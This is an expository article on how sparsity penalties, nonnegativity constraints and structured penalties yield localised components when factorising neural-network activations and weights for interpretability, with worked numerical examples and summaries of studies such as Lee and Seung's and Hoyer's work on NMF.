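# Sparsity Penalties and Localised Components in Matrix and Tensor Factorisations of Neural Networks

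## Factorising a network's activations or weights into components

Matrix factorisation methods approximate a large table of numbers as the product of two smaller tables. Engineers and statisticians use them to find a few recurring patterns in data such as photographs, documents or chemical spectra. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained neural networks compute their outputs, record the numbers inside a network, factorise them, and try to interpret the resulting patterns as the parts that produce the network's behaviour.

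A plain factorisation tends to give patterns that involve every neuron and every input a little, and people can seldom say what they represent. A sparsity penalty is a term in the fitting objective that favours patterns with many zeros. A pattern that is nonzero on only a small part of the data is a *localised component*.

### Collecting activations into a matrix

A neural network is a stack of layers, each with many units called neurons. A neuron multiplies the numbers from the layer below by its weights, adds the products, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The result is the neuron's *activation* on that input. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input, while the activations change with the input. One common nonlinear function, the ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero, so neurons that use it never have negative activations.

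Image networks run the same detectors, called *channels*, at every position in an image. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), a study of the image classifier GoogLeNet, therefore represents a layer's activations as a cube, with two axes for position and a third for channel. A layer with 14 × 14 positions and 500 channels produces 98,000 activations for a single image. A researcher can flatten these into a matrix with 500 rows, one per channel, and 196 columns, one per position.

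Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current models are transformers. Each transformer layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which processes each token separately. Both blocks add their output to a running vector called the residual stream. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) recorded the activations inside the MLP blocks while a model processed a long text, and stacked them into a matrix with one row per neuron and one column per token.

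In both cases the result is a data matrix V with m rows (neurons or channels) and n columns (inputs, tokens or image positions). Entry v_ij is the activation of neuron i on input j. A layer's weights already form a matrix, with one row for each receiving neuron and one column for each sending neuron, so the same algebra applies.

Some records have more than two natural axes, such as image, position and channel, and so form a tensor. Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tensor Methods for Language Models* that many objects inside a transformer, including activations, are tensors. The CP and Tucker decompositions extend factorisation to tensors without flattening them first.

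### Why single neurons are hard to read

The obvious way to interpret a layer is to take one neuron at a time and look for what the inputs that activate it most have in common. This works for some neurons but not others. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) that respond to curves of one particular orientation, and gave seven separate arguments for this interpretation. The same network also contains a neuron, 4e:55, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The researchers looked for a shape common to all three and did not find one. Images optimised to excite the neuron contained whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts.

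A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is *polysemantic*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses a stricter test, which also requires that changing the neuron's activation changes the network's behaviour on each of the concepts. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts several examples from the image classifier ResNet50, including one neuron that responds to lipstick and wild boars, and another that responds to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks.

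Polysemantic neurons cause the most trouble when researchers try to trace a computation from layer to layer. According to Olah and colleagues, if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

Why polysemantic neurons form is less settled. The best-known explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has neurons, so features must share neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) develops this hypothesis in small artificial networks, where clean and polysemantic neurons occur together, as they do in real networks. It also notes that the share of polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1 rises with depth, and that neurons in the first MLP layer of language models are often extremely polysemantic. *Finding Neurons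 in a Haystack* (2023) explains that a layer with no more features than neurons can still have polysemantic neurons if the features lie along directions rotated away from the neuron axes. Barez and colleagues therefore treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis and warn against inferring it from polysemantic neurons alone.

Some of the measured polysemanticity may also be an artefact of words having more than one sense. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) tested neurons on such words. About 57% of the input pairs that activated neurons flagged as polysemantic shared a word form and did not involve a truly different concept. This result should lower estimates of how many neurons in language models mix unrelated ideas, but it does not apply to the example of cats and cars.

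Even if every neuron had one clear meaning, each image would produce tens of thousands of activations, too many for a person to inspect. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* observes that many channels and positions vary together, so it makes sense to treat them as one unit. In language models, Shafran and colleagues found that the components for different weekdays share a core set of neurons and differ in a few neurons exclusive to each day. Someone who inspected those neurons one at a time would not be able to identify the days or what they have in common. Researchers are therefore interested in weighted groups of neurons, which factorisation can find without deciding in advance what the groups should mean.

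### The factorisation V ≈ WH

A factorisation of rank k approximates the m × n matrix V by a product WH, where W has m rows and k columns, and H has k rows and n columns. Entry by entry,

v_ij ≈ w_i1 h_1j + w_i2 h_2j + … + w_ik h_kj.

W and H are the *factor matrices*, and a *component* is one column of W together with the matching row of H. The column is a pattern over neurons. The row holds the component's *coefficients*, which give the strength of that pattern in each input. For example, in the matrix that Shafran and colleagues built from Llama 3.1, one component had its largest coefficients on tokens from phrases such as "a campaign that would resonate more strongly", and they labelled it "resonate".

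*Rank* here means the number of components, k, which determines how much the factorisation compresses the data. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2018) factorises 13,232 photographs of faces, each with 10,201 pixels, using 49 components. The data matrix has about 135 million entries, and the two factor matrices together have about 1.1 million.

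Researchers usually measure how well WH approximates V by the squared *reconstruction error*, the sum of (v_ij − (WH)_ij)² over all entries, and often report it as a fraction of the data's total variance. The *singular value decomposition* (SVD) writes V as a sum of components, ordered by size, whose neuron patterns are all at right angles to one another, as are their rows of coefficients. Keeping the k largest components gives the smallest possible error at rank k, as Carl Eckart and Gale Young proved in 1936. Principal component analysis (PCA) is the same calculation after subtracting each neuron's mean. Adding a penalty or constraint on W or H therefore cannot reduce the error at a given rank below the SVD's.

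Three measures describe the size and sparsity of a list of numbers. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of squares, the L1 norm is the sum of absolute values, and L0 is the count of nonzero entries. The lists (3, 4, 0) and (5, 0, 0) both have an L2 norm of 5, but their L1 norms are 7 and 5, and their L0 counts are 2 and 1. At a fixed L2 norm, a list with only one nonzero entry has the lowest L1 norm. When L2 norms differ, a lower L1 norm may not mean a sparser list. For example, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) has an L1 norm of 1.5, although none of its entries is zero.

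Researchers can also restrict the signs of the factors' entries. *Nonnegative matrix factorisation* (NMF), which Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung made popular in 1999, requires both factors to be nonnegative. It suits ReLU activations, which are never negative. *Semi-NMF* requires only the coefficients to be nonnegative. Shafran and colleagues chose it because MLP activations in language models often include both positive and negative values.

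### Why an unconstrained factorisation has no preferred components

For any invertible k × k matrix R, replacing W by WR and H by R⁻¹H leaves the product unchanged, because (WR)(R⁻¹H) = WH. The new components may look nothing like the old ones, but the reconstruction error is exactly the same.

An example with two neurons and two inputs shows this. Let V = [4 2; 2 4], where the semicolon separates the rows. The first neuron has activation 4 on the first input and 2 on the second, and the second neuron has activation 2 on the first input and 4 on the second. All three factorisations below reproduce V exactly.

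| R | WR | R⁻¹H | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1 0; 0 1] | [1 0; 0 1] | [4 2; 2 4] | Each component is a single neuron, and both inputs use both components |
| [1 1; 1 −1] | [1 1; 1 −1] | [3 3; 1 −1] | One component is the two neurons together, the other is the difference between them |
| [2 1; 1 2] | [2 1; 1 2] | [2 0; 0 2] | Each component involves both neurons, and each input uses a single component |

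The first row of the table suggests that the network has two separate detectors, the second suggests an overall level and a contrast, and the third suggests two kinds of input. The data give no basis for choosing among these interpretations. A larger matrix does not reduce the ambiguity, because R has k² entries that can vary freely. With the 100 components that Shafran and colleagues often used, an unconstrained fit leaves 10,000 numbers undetermined.

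The interpretation stays the same if R only reorders the components, or doubles a column of W while halving the matching row of H. Fu and colleagues call these cases unavoidable and, for most purposes, inconsequential. The components can't be interpreted until an additional requirement removes the remaining freedom in R.

The SVD requires its components to be at right angles, which makes its answer essentially unique as long as no two components have the same size. In the example, it gives the second row of the table, up to scale. But a network has no evident reason to arrange its concepts at right angles. The SVD also cannot return more components than there are neurons. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) makes a related objection to using it on weights, that it cannot identify mechanisms in superposition. The SVD can still improve on single neurons. In *Neuron-based explanations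 of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) compared neurons with the principal components of the activations in AlexNet, an early image classifier, and judged the principal components both more complete and easier to interpret.

Requiring nonnegative entries rules out the second row of the table, which contains negative entries, and leaves the first and third. Fu and colleagues explain that constraints remove many of the possible matrices R and, under certain conditions on the data, remove all but the harmless ones. This small example does not meet those conditions, so choosing between the two remaining rows requires another criterion. Sparsity can serve as that criterion, but the same four numbers are factorised differently depending on where it is applied. Preferring zeros in W selects the first row, while preferring zeros in H selects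 the third.

### What "localised" can mean

The word "localised" is ambiguous unless the axis is named. In a factorisation of activations, a column of W with few nonzero entries is localised on neurons, so the component involves only a few of them. A row of H with few nonzero entries is localised on inputs, so the component appears in only a few of them. A sparse column of H means that a given input uses few components, though each component may still appear in many inputs. In a factorisation of weights, the two axes are the neurons that receive signals and the neurons that send them.

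Image positions can be either the rows or the columns of V. In the face photographs of Fu and colleagues, the rows are pixels, so the components that show an eye or a nose are localised in W. In a flattened activation cube, the columns are positions, so a component confined to one corner of the picture has a sparse row in H. If the matrix holds many images, each column is a pair of image and position, so a sparse row of H could belong to a component that appears at one spot in every image or to one that covers the whole of a single image. A tensor distinguishes these cases by keeping image and position on separate axes.

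Localisation on neurons also requires the neuron axes to be meaningful. Barez and colleagues explain that they are meaningful inside an MLP block because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes the axes a *privileged basis*. No such operation singles out the axes of the residual stream. One could multiply every activation vector there by an invertible matrix Q and undo the change wherever later layers read the vector, without changing the network's behaviour. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* illustrates this with three concepts whose codes one can replace with quite different numbers with no visible effect.

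Q is a separate freedom from the matrix R, which mixes components without changing the data. Q changes the data from V to QV and the components from W to QW, but leaves H unchanged. A pattern over few neurons in the residual stream would therefore disappear under a change that makes no difference to the network, whereas a pattern over few inputs would survive. Consistent with this reasoning, Shafran and colleagues look for small groups of neurons inside MLP blocks, and the sparse autoencoders that researchers commonly train on the residual stream put their sparsity in the coefficients.

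## How an L1 penalty sets the entries of a component to zero

The effect of an L1 penalty is easiest to follow on a single component whose coefficients are already known, so that only its pattern over neurons or pixels remains to be found. Write the pattern as a column w with m entries, and the coefficients as a column h with n entries, scaled so that their squares sum to 1. In the full factorisation w is a column of W, and hᵀ is the matching row of H. The fit chooses w to minimise

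½‖V − whᵀ‖² + λ‖w‖₁.

The first term is half the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 norm of w multiplied by the *penalty strength* λ, which the researcher chooses. When λ = 0, the problem is an ordinary least-squares fit.

### Soft thresholding

Let c = Vh. Because h has unit length, multiplying out the square gives ‖w − c‖² plus an amount that does not depend on w. Apart from that constant, the objective is

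½(w_1 − c_1)² + λ|w_1| + ½(w_2 − c_2)² + λ|w_2| + … + ½(w_m − c_m)² + λ|w_m|.

No term contains two different entries of w, so the problem with m unknowns splits into m problems with one unknown each. The number c_i is the value w_i would take without the penalty.

Suppose c_i is positive, and consider raising w_i from zero. The error term falls at a rate of c_i − w_i, while the penalty rises at a constant rate of λ. If c_i is no larger than λ, even the first small step costs more than it gains, and the best value is exactly zero. If c_i is larger, it pays to raise w_i until the two rates match, at w_i = c_i − λ. Negative values mirror this, which gives

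- w_i = c_i − λ, if c_i > λ
- w_i = 0, if c_i lies between −λ and λ
- w_i = c_i + λ, if c_i < −λ.

This rule is *soft thresholding*. The textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) writes it as sign(c_i) · max(|c_i| − λ, 0). Every penalty has a corresponding rule, called its proximal operator, for trading closeness to c against the size of the penalty. *Convex and Network Flow Optimization for Structured Sparsity* (2011) credits the idea to Moreau's 1962 work and notes that the rule often has a closed form.

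With a squared L2 penalty, (λ/2)‖w‖², the solution is instead w_i = c_i/(1 + λ), which shrinks every entry by the same proportion and is zero only if c_i is zero. The derivative of the penalty with respect to w_i is λw_i, which goes to zero as w_i does, so when c_i is nonzero, a small enough step from zero towards c_i always lowers the objective. The table applies both penalties to c = (5, 3, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2).

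| Entry | No penalty | L1, λ = 0.5 | L1, λ = 1 | Squared L2, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4.5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

If the entries of a component must be nonnegative, the rule becomes w_i = max(c_i − λ, 0). This gives the same result for the vector in the table. The two rules can differ when c_i is negative. For example, an entry with c_i = −3 and λ = 1 becomes −2 under the ordinary rule and 0 under the nonnegative one.

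### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty also reduces the size of the entries that stay nonzero, a bias called *shrinkage*. At λ = 1 the two surviving entries each lose 1, a fifth of the larger and a third of the smaller, so their ratio changes from 5:3 to 2:1. In the example, shrinkage accounts for 2 of the 2.56 that the penalty adds to the squared error, and the entries set to zero account for the rest.

One remedy is to use the penalty only to decide which entries are zero, then refit the others without it. In the example, the refit gives (5, 3, 0, 0, 0). Yang, Wen and Li (2019) did something similar in *DeepHoyer* to prune image classifiers. They trained with a penalty, deleted the weights that had become very small, and retrained the rest without the penalty.

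They also replaced the L1 norm itself, because it pushes large and small weights down at the same speed. Their penalty is (Σ|w_i|)²/Σw_i², which stays the same if every entry doubles. Its gradient pushes an entry towards zero if its size is below Σw_i²/Σ|w_i| and away from zero if it is above. For the vector in the table that threshold is about 3.8, so the 5 would grow and the 3 would shrink along with the small entries. The penalty can therefore avoid shrinking the largest entries, but it can still shrink a sizeable one, because the threshold depends on all the entries. The penalty is also not convex, so a fit can settle in a solution that is not the best one.

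### Fitting both factors

In practice h is not known in advance, so the usual method, *alternating minimisation*, fixes one factor while solving for the other, then swaps their roles. It starts from random coefficients of unit length, and each round has three steps.

1. Update W. For each component, subtract all the other components from V, multiply what remains by h to get c, and soft-threshold c to get the new w.
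2. Update H. For each component, multiply the transpose of the same remainder by the new w. The result has the best direction for h.
3. Fix the scale by dividing h by its length, since otherwise the fit could lower the penalty for nothing by shrinking w and enlarging h.

The rounds repeat until the objective barely changes. In *Structured Sparse Principal Component Analysis*, Jenatton, Obozinski and Bach (2009) typically stopped once a round lowered it by less than about one part in a thousand. If λ exceeds every |c_i| for some component, step 1 sets all of w to zero, and the algorithm has to drop or restart that component.

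To make the coefficients sparse instead, one holds w at unit length and soft-thresholds Vᵀw. The penalised matrix decomposition of Witten and colleagues thresholds both factors. According to *A constrained singular value decomposition method that integrates sparsity and orthogonality*, the method rescales each factor to unit length after thresholding it, and chooses λ at each update so that the factor's L1 norm meets a preset target. It fits one component at a time, subtracting each from the data before fitting the next. Jenatton and colleagues update all the components together.

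Each update solves its own problem exactly, so the objective never rises and the procedure converges, though not necessarily to the best answer. De Pierrefeu, Löfstedt and colleagues (2016), in *Structured Sparse Principal Components Analysis with the TV-Elastic Net penalty*, describe this kind of problem as convex in either factor alone but not in both together, so a global optimum is not guaranteed. For the nonnegative version, Wang, Cong and Ristaniemi (2018), in *Sparse Nonnegative CANDECOMP/PARAFAC Decomposition in Block Coordinate Descent Framework*, state that finding the global optimum is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

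A matrix with two neurons and two inputs shows the problem. Let V = [3 0; 0 2], so that each neuron is active on one input only, and fit a single component. The better choice is the first neuron, which has the larger activation. Suppose the random start favours the second input, with h = (0.1, 0.995). Without a penalty, each round multiplies the ratio of the first coefficient to the second by 9/4, and after a few rounds the fit has moved to the first neuron. With λ = 0.5, the first round gives c = (0.3, 1.99). Soft thresholding sets the 0.3 to zero, w becomes (0, 1.49), and the next h is exactly (0, 1). The first neuron's coefficient then stays at zero, because its entry in c is zero in every later round. The fit ends with an objective of 5.375, whereas fitting the first neuron would have given 3.375.

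If the entries of a better component start out small, they fall below the threshold and the penalty sets them to zero before they can grow. The fit can therefore get stuck at a worse solution where an unpenalised fit would not. The common precaution is to run the fit from many random starts and keep the best result. Jenatton and colleagues used 20 starts for each method they compared and selected the run that classified held-out photographs best.

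### Sparse components are not always contiguous

The L1 norm depends on the sizes of a component's entries, not their positions. Shuffling the rows of V, for example by rearranging the pixels of every photograph in the same way, applies the same shuffle to the entries of c. Soft thresholding treats each entry as before, so the fit returns the old component with its entries shuffled, and the error and penalty do not change. The fit therefore does not favour patches over scattered pixels.

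When an L1 penalty or a nonnegativity constraint produces a neat patch, the patch comes from correlations in the data. Neighbouring pixels in aligned face photographs tend to brighten and darken together, so their entries in c exceed the threshold together. *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding* (2009) reports that nonnegative factorisation gave fairly localised components on two sets of faces, but not on small patches cut from natural images. Dictionary learning with sparse coefficients did find localised components on those image patches.

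De Pierrefeu and colleagues generated 50 sets of 500 noisy images, each a random mixture of three known patterns: two dots at the top, two dots at the bottom, and one dot in the middle. Sparse PCA, which uses an L1 penalty, produced components scattered across the image. Adding a *total-variation* penalty gave clear regions close to the true ones and a lower reconstruction error on images not used in the fit.

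Total variation is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring entries. For a line of pixels it is Σ|w_(i+1) − w_i|, and for an image it combines the differences along each direction.

| Pattern | Nonzero entries | L1 norm | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0) | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The L1 norm is the same for both components, but total variation is three times as large for the scattered one. Total variation favours flat regions with few edges, whether or not those regions are zero, so researchers usually combine it with an L1 penalty to produce the zeros. The combination makes each update harder. De Pierrefeu and colleagues knew of no closed-form solution for the combined penalty, so they approximated total variation with a smooth function and handled the L1 part by soft-thresholding. Their simulation favours the method somewhat,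 because the true patterns were made of compact dots.

The same penalty works on any ordered axis. *A Selective Review of Multi-Level Omics Data Integration Using Variable Selection* describes a study in which Witten and colleagues related gene activity to duplicated or missing stretches of DNA. They used a plain L1 penalty for the genes and the *fused lasso*, the one-dimensional form of total variation, for the DNA, where such changes cover contiguous regions.

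A *group penalty* is λ times the sum of the L2 norms of groups of entries, which the researcher chooses beforehand. The update in *Adaptive Three Operator Splitting* (2018) multiplies each group c_g of c by 1 − λ/‖c_g‖, where ‖c_g‖ is the group's L2 norm, or sets the whole group to zero if that factor is negative. The ratios between entries in a nonzero group therefore stay the same. If the first two entries of the earlier vector form one group and the last three another, the result is (4.14, 2.49, 0, 0, 0) at λ = 1 and (4.57, 2.74, 0.20, 0.13, 0.07) at λ = 0.5. The plain L1 penalty set the last two entries to zero at λ = 0.5.

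Overlapping groups can restrict a component's nonzero entries to a particular kind of shape. Jenatton and colleagues defined each group as the pixels on one side of a horizontal or vertical line. Setting some of these half-planes to zero leaves a rectangle of nonzero pixels, and adding diagonal lines allows other convex shapes. They fitted 36 components to photographs of faces, reduced to 38 × 27 pixels. Some of their components covered compact areas such as the eyes and mouth, while nonnegative factorisation gave sparse components with no spatial constraint.

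They then classified photographs of people wearing sunglasses or scarves, using components learned from uncovered faces. The structured components did better than PCA, nonnegative factorisation and sparse PCA, and sparse PCA did poorly. They credit the local components for the improvement. However, a single convex component could not represent the pair of dots in de Pierrefeu and colleagues' simulation. A component learned with a total variation penalty can, because the penalty applies to edges and not to the number of separate patches.

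The L1 penalty does not depend on the order of a component's entries. In neural networks, this matters along the axis of image positions but hardly at all along the axis of neurons. Renumbering the neurons in an MLP block, and reordering the weights to match, leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, so a penalty that does not depend on their order is the right one for this axis.

### The penalty depends on the axes

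Renumbering the neurons does not change a component's L1 norm, but rotating the axes can. The component (5, 0) has an L1 norm of 5. Rotating both the data and the component by 45 degrees turns the component into (3.54, 3.54), which has an L1 norm of 7.07 and no zeros. The reconstruction error is the same in both cases, so whether a component is sparse depends on the axes in which the data are recorded. Pixels are a natural choice of axes, and so are the neurons inside an MLP block, which form a privileged basis.

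Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measured how much the choice of basis matters at a single point in Llama 3.1 8B, the weight matrix that maps an MLP block's neuron activations to its output to the residual stream. They searched on each side of this matrix for the smallest set of units that could account for the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. The sets they found among the activations were about 100 times smaller than those among the outputs. With a better method of ranking units, about 200 neurons were enough. The task is narrow, and the sets come from measuring each unit's effect on the model's answer, not from a factorisation. The comparison is still instructive because only a linear map separates the activations from the outputs.

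The residual stream should in theory have no privileged basis. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, confirmed part of this by rotating the stream of a trained model, along with every weight matrix that reads from it or writes to it, which hardly changed the model's performance. But in a 200-million-parameter model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer took extreme values that the others did not. After ruling out several explanations, they tentatively attributed this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales the update to each weight separately, so its updates depend on the choice of axes. In the forum post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a small language model trained with plain gradient descent instead of Adam had no special axes, which supports this explanation.

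Under an L1 penalty on residual-stream patterns, coordinates with extreme values will tend to have large entries in c for many components, so soft thresholding would keep those entries and set the rest to zero. The components would look localised, but the localisation could be a by-product of the training algorithm.

The coordinates may still have some meaning. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, studied the residual streams of 12 language models. They matched each unit of one model to the most correlated axis of another, then repeated the test after rotating the axes at random. The average correlation on held-out sentences was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 with the rotated ones. The gap is small, but the original axes matched better in all 12 pairs. Linear predictors of grammatical and word-meaning features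 also concentrated their weight on fewer units in the original axes. However, the best rotation they found matched far better than the original axes, so most of the structure lies in other directions.

In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) found even less agreement between two 12-layer models that differed only in their random starting point. After Oskin aligned the directions from which the models read their predictions, their sets of concept directions were about 90 degrees apart, no closer than unrelated sets would be. Oskin compared whole sets of directions, while de Varda and colleagues compared single axes, so models could slightly favour the same axes even if their concept directions mostly differ. Even so, a list of the residual coordinates in a sparse component would probably not carry over from one trained model to the next.

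## Nonnegative factorisation and the choice of which factor to penalise

Nonnegative matrix factorisation (NMF) only forbids negative entries in W and H, but its factors can contain many exact zeros without any sparsity penalty. On some image data, its components look like parts of the pictured objects. On other data they don't, and researchers add a sparsity constraint to either the patterns in W or the coefficients in H. These two choices can give opposite results on the same photographs.

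### Why forbidding subtraction tends to give parts

Suppose pixel i is black in image j, so v_ij = 0. In an unconstrained factorisation, one component can add brightness there and another can take it away. If W and H are nonnegative, no term in the sum w_i1 h_1j + … + w_ik h_kj can be negative, so in an exact factorisation every term must be zero. Any component that image j uses must therefore be black wherever image j is black, and a component that several images share must be black wherever any of them is black.

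The three four-pixel images (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 1) have SVD components (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1, −1), up to scale. The SVD builds the first image by adding half of each component, which cancel on the last two pixels. Nonnegative factors cannot cancel, so any component used in the first image must be zero on the last two pixels, and any component used in the second must be zero on the first two. The only nonnegative factorisation with two components therefore uses (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which are the two halves of the third image.

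Lee and Seung applied NMF in 1999 to the CBCL set of 2,429 face photographs, each 19 × 19 pixels. With 49 components, NMF gave versions of mouths, noses, eyes and other parts in various positions. PCA gave patterns that covered the whole face, and so did vector quantisation, which represents each photograph by a single prototype. Hoyer (2004), in *Non-negative Matrix Factorization with Sparseness Constraints*, repeated the NMF experiment on the same photographs and also found parts.

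The result did not carry over to another collection of faces, the ORL photographs. Li, Hou and colleagues (2001), in *Learning Spatially Localized, Parts-Based Representation*, applied NMF to them and got components that covered the whole face, which Hoyer confirmed. Li and colleagues mainly blamed the poorer alignment of the ORL photographs. This is plausible, because a component is a fixed set of pixels and cannot represent the eyes in two photographs if they sit higher in one than in the other.

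Their remedy was *local NMF*. According to Spratling (2006), *Learning Image Components for Object Recognition*, the method requires the components to be orthogonal. Two nonnegative components can be orthogonal only if no pixel is nonzero in both. Local NMF did produce local components on ORL, but the orthogonality requirement makes it unsuitable for overlapping parts, and it failed every test in which Spratling used them.

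### When a nonnegative factorisation is unique

Adding 1 to every pixel in the example, as a uniform background light would, changes the images to (2, 2, 1, 1), (1, 1, 2, 2) and (2, 2, 2, 2). The components (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) still reproduce them exactly, but so do the first two images themselves, because adding them and multiplying by 2/3 gives the third image. Donoho and Stodden showed in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* that many different nonnegative factorisations exist whenever every entry of the data is above zero. The matrix [4 2; 2 4] from the introduction is another case.

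Some black pixels are therefore necessary, but they aren't enough. *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022) gives a condition that every unique factorisation must meet. The nonzero pixels of one component must not include all the nonzero pixels of another, and the images that use one component must not include all the images that use another. To see why, suppose component 2 covers every pixel of component 1, and write h_1 and h_2 for their rows of coefficients. Then

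w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2 = w_1 (h_1 + t h_2) + (w_2 − t w_1) h_2,

and for a small positive t nothing on the right is negative. The fit can move some of component 1 out of component 2 without changing the product. The same argument works with W and H exchanged, so uniqueness needs zeros in both factors.

Donoho and Stodden also found conditions that guarantee the right answer. They considered pictures of an object with several moving parts, each of which can take several positions, and required three things:

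- Each image is a sum of nonnegative patterns, one for each part in its current position.
- Each part in each position has a pixel that no other pattern uses.
- The collection contains every combination of positions.

*A Characterization of the Non-Uniqueness of Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (2016) points out a missing condition, that each part must have more than two positions. If a figure has two limbs with two positions each, there are only four possible images, so four components could be the four whole images.

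Donoho and Stodden tested the theory on Swimmer, a set of 256 drawings of a stick figure with four limbs, each in one of four positions. NMF recovered all 16 limb patterns, but faint copies of the torso contaminated several of them. The torso violates the theory's conditions because it is the same in every drawing. Each drawing also contains exactly one position of each limb, so the fit can attach the torso to all four positions of any one limb, or spread it over several limbs, without changing the product.

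Few real collections contain every combination of parts. Later work replaced these requirements with a weaker one, the *sufficiently scattered condition*, and *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017) reports that NMF has a unique answer if both W and H satisfy it. Saha, Barbarino and Gillis (2025) give the exact definition in *Identifiability of Nonnegative Tucker Decompositions*. Among other things, the condition on H requires that, for each component, some mixture of the images without it contains all the other components equally. A component present in every image, like the torso, violates this requirement.

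In semi-NMF, W can have negative entries, so a black pixel no longer forces anything to zero. Recovery then depends more on the coefficients. In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026) derived the first necessary and sufficient conditions for recovery in one form of semi-NMF, which also penalises the squared size of the weights and activities. Roughly, the true coefficients, plotted against one another, must fill a shape close enough to a rectangle, and how close depends on how much the patterns overlap.

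### Hoyer sparseness and the projection that enforces it

Plain NMF gives whatever degree of sparsity the data happen to produce. Hoyer wanted to set it directly, and defined the sparseness of a list x with n entries as

sparseness(x) = (√n − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1),

where ‖x‖₁ is the L1 norm and ‖x‖₂ the L2 norm. The score is 0 if all entries are equal and 1 if only one is nonzero. For 16 entries of which four are equal and the rest zero, the ratio of the norms is 4/2 = 2, so the score is (4 − 2)/(4 − 1) = 0.67. The score ignores scale, like the penalty that Yang and colleagues used for pruning, which is the square of the same ratio.

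In a 361-pixel CBCL photograph, a component of equally bright pixels has a sparseness of 0.8 if it covers about 21 pixels and 0.2 if it covers about 237.

The researcher chooses a target sparseness for the columns of W, the rows of H, or both, instead of choosing λ. The algorithm keeps the L2 norm of each column of W fixed and calculates the L1 norm that gives the target sparseness. It then replaces the column with the closest nonnegative vector that has those two norms. For example, the column (4, 2, 2, 1) has an L2 norm of 5, an L1 norm of 9 and a sparseness of 0.2. A target of 0.6 requires an L1 norm of 5 × (2 − 0.6) = 7.

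1. Add the same amount to every entry so that they sum to 7. This gives (3.5, 1.5, 1.5, 0.5).
2. Move the list directly away from the point where all entries equal 1.75, which keeps the sum at 7, until the L2 norm is 5. This gives (4.62, 1.34, 1.34, −0.30).
3. If no entry is negative, stop. Otherwise set the negative entries to zero for good, and subtract an equal amount from each of the others to bring the sum back to 7. This gives (4.52, 1.24, 1.24, 0).
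4. Repeat from step 2 with the remaining entries. This gives (4.74, 1.13, 1.13, 0), which has no negative entries, so the projection is finished.

Soft thresholding with λ = 1 would have turned the same column into (3, 1, 1, 0). Hoyer's projection preserves the column's overall size, so the largest entry grows from 4 to 4.74 while the middle ones shrink. Like soft thresholding, it distorts the ratios between entries.

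Hoyer had no proof that the projection is fast, but in tests on vectors of up to 10,000 entries it never needed more than 10 iterations, even when raising the sparseness from 0.1 to 0.9.

The algorithm alternates between updating W and H. To update a constrained W, it takes a gradient step, replacing W by W − μ(WH − V)Hᵀ with μ adjusted so that the error falls, and then projects each column. It updates a constrained H in the same way, but projects the rows and gives each one unit length. An unconstrained factor gets Lee and Seung's update instead, which for W multiplies each entry by the corresponding entry of VHᵀ and divides by that of WHHᵀ. All of these numbers are nonnegative, so the new entry is too.

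### Hoyer's experiments on W and H

Hoyer saw no general answer to which factor should be sparse, since transposing the data matrix V swaps their roles. In his example, a doctor has a table with symptoms as rows and patients as columns. Most diseases are rare, so the coefficients should be sparse, but one disease can cause many symptoms, so the symptom patterns should be free to be dense. For a collection of pictures, he thought it might make sense to require both factors to be sparse, since an object appears in few pictures and fills only a small part of each.

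He then varied the constraint on three kinds of data. The third was patches of natural scenes. He filtered these to keep the fine detail and put positive and negative contrast into separate rows of V, which makes every entry nonnegative and roughly imitates the retina.

| Data | Constraint | Components |
|---|---|---|
| CBCL faces | None | Local parts |
| CBCL faces | Sparseness of W 0.8 | Local parts, similar to plain NMF |
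| CBCL faces | Sparseness of H 0.8 | Whole faces |
| CBCL faces | Sparseness of W 0.2 | Whole faces |
| ORL faces | None | Whole faces |
| ORL faces | Sparseness of W 0.5, 0.6, then 0.75 | From whole faces to local parts |
| Natural patches | None | Round blobs |
| Natural patches | Sparseness of H 0.85 | Oriented edges and lines |

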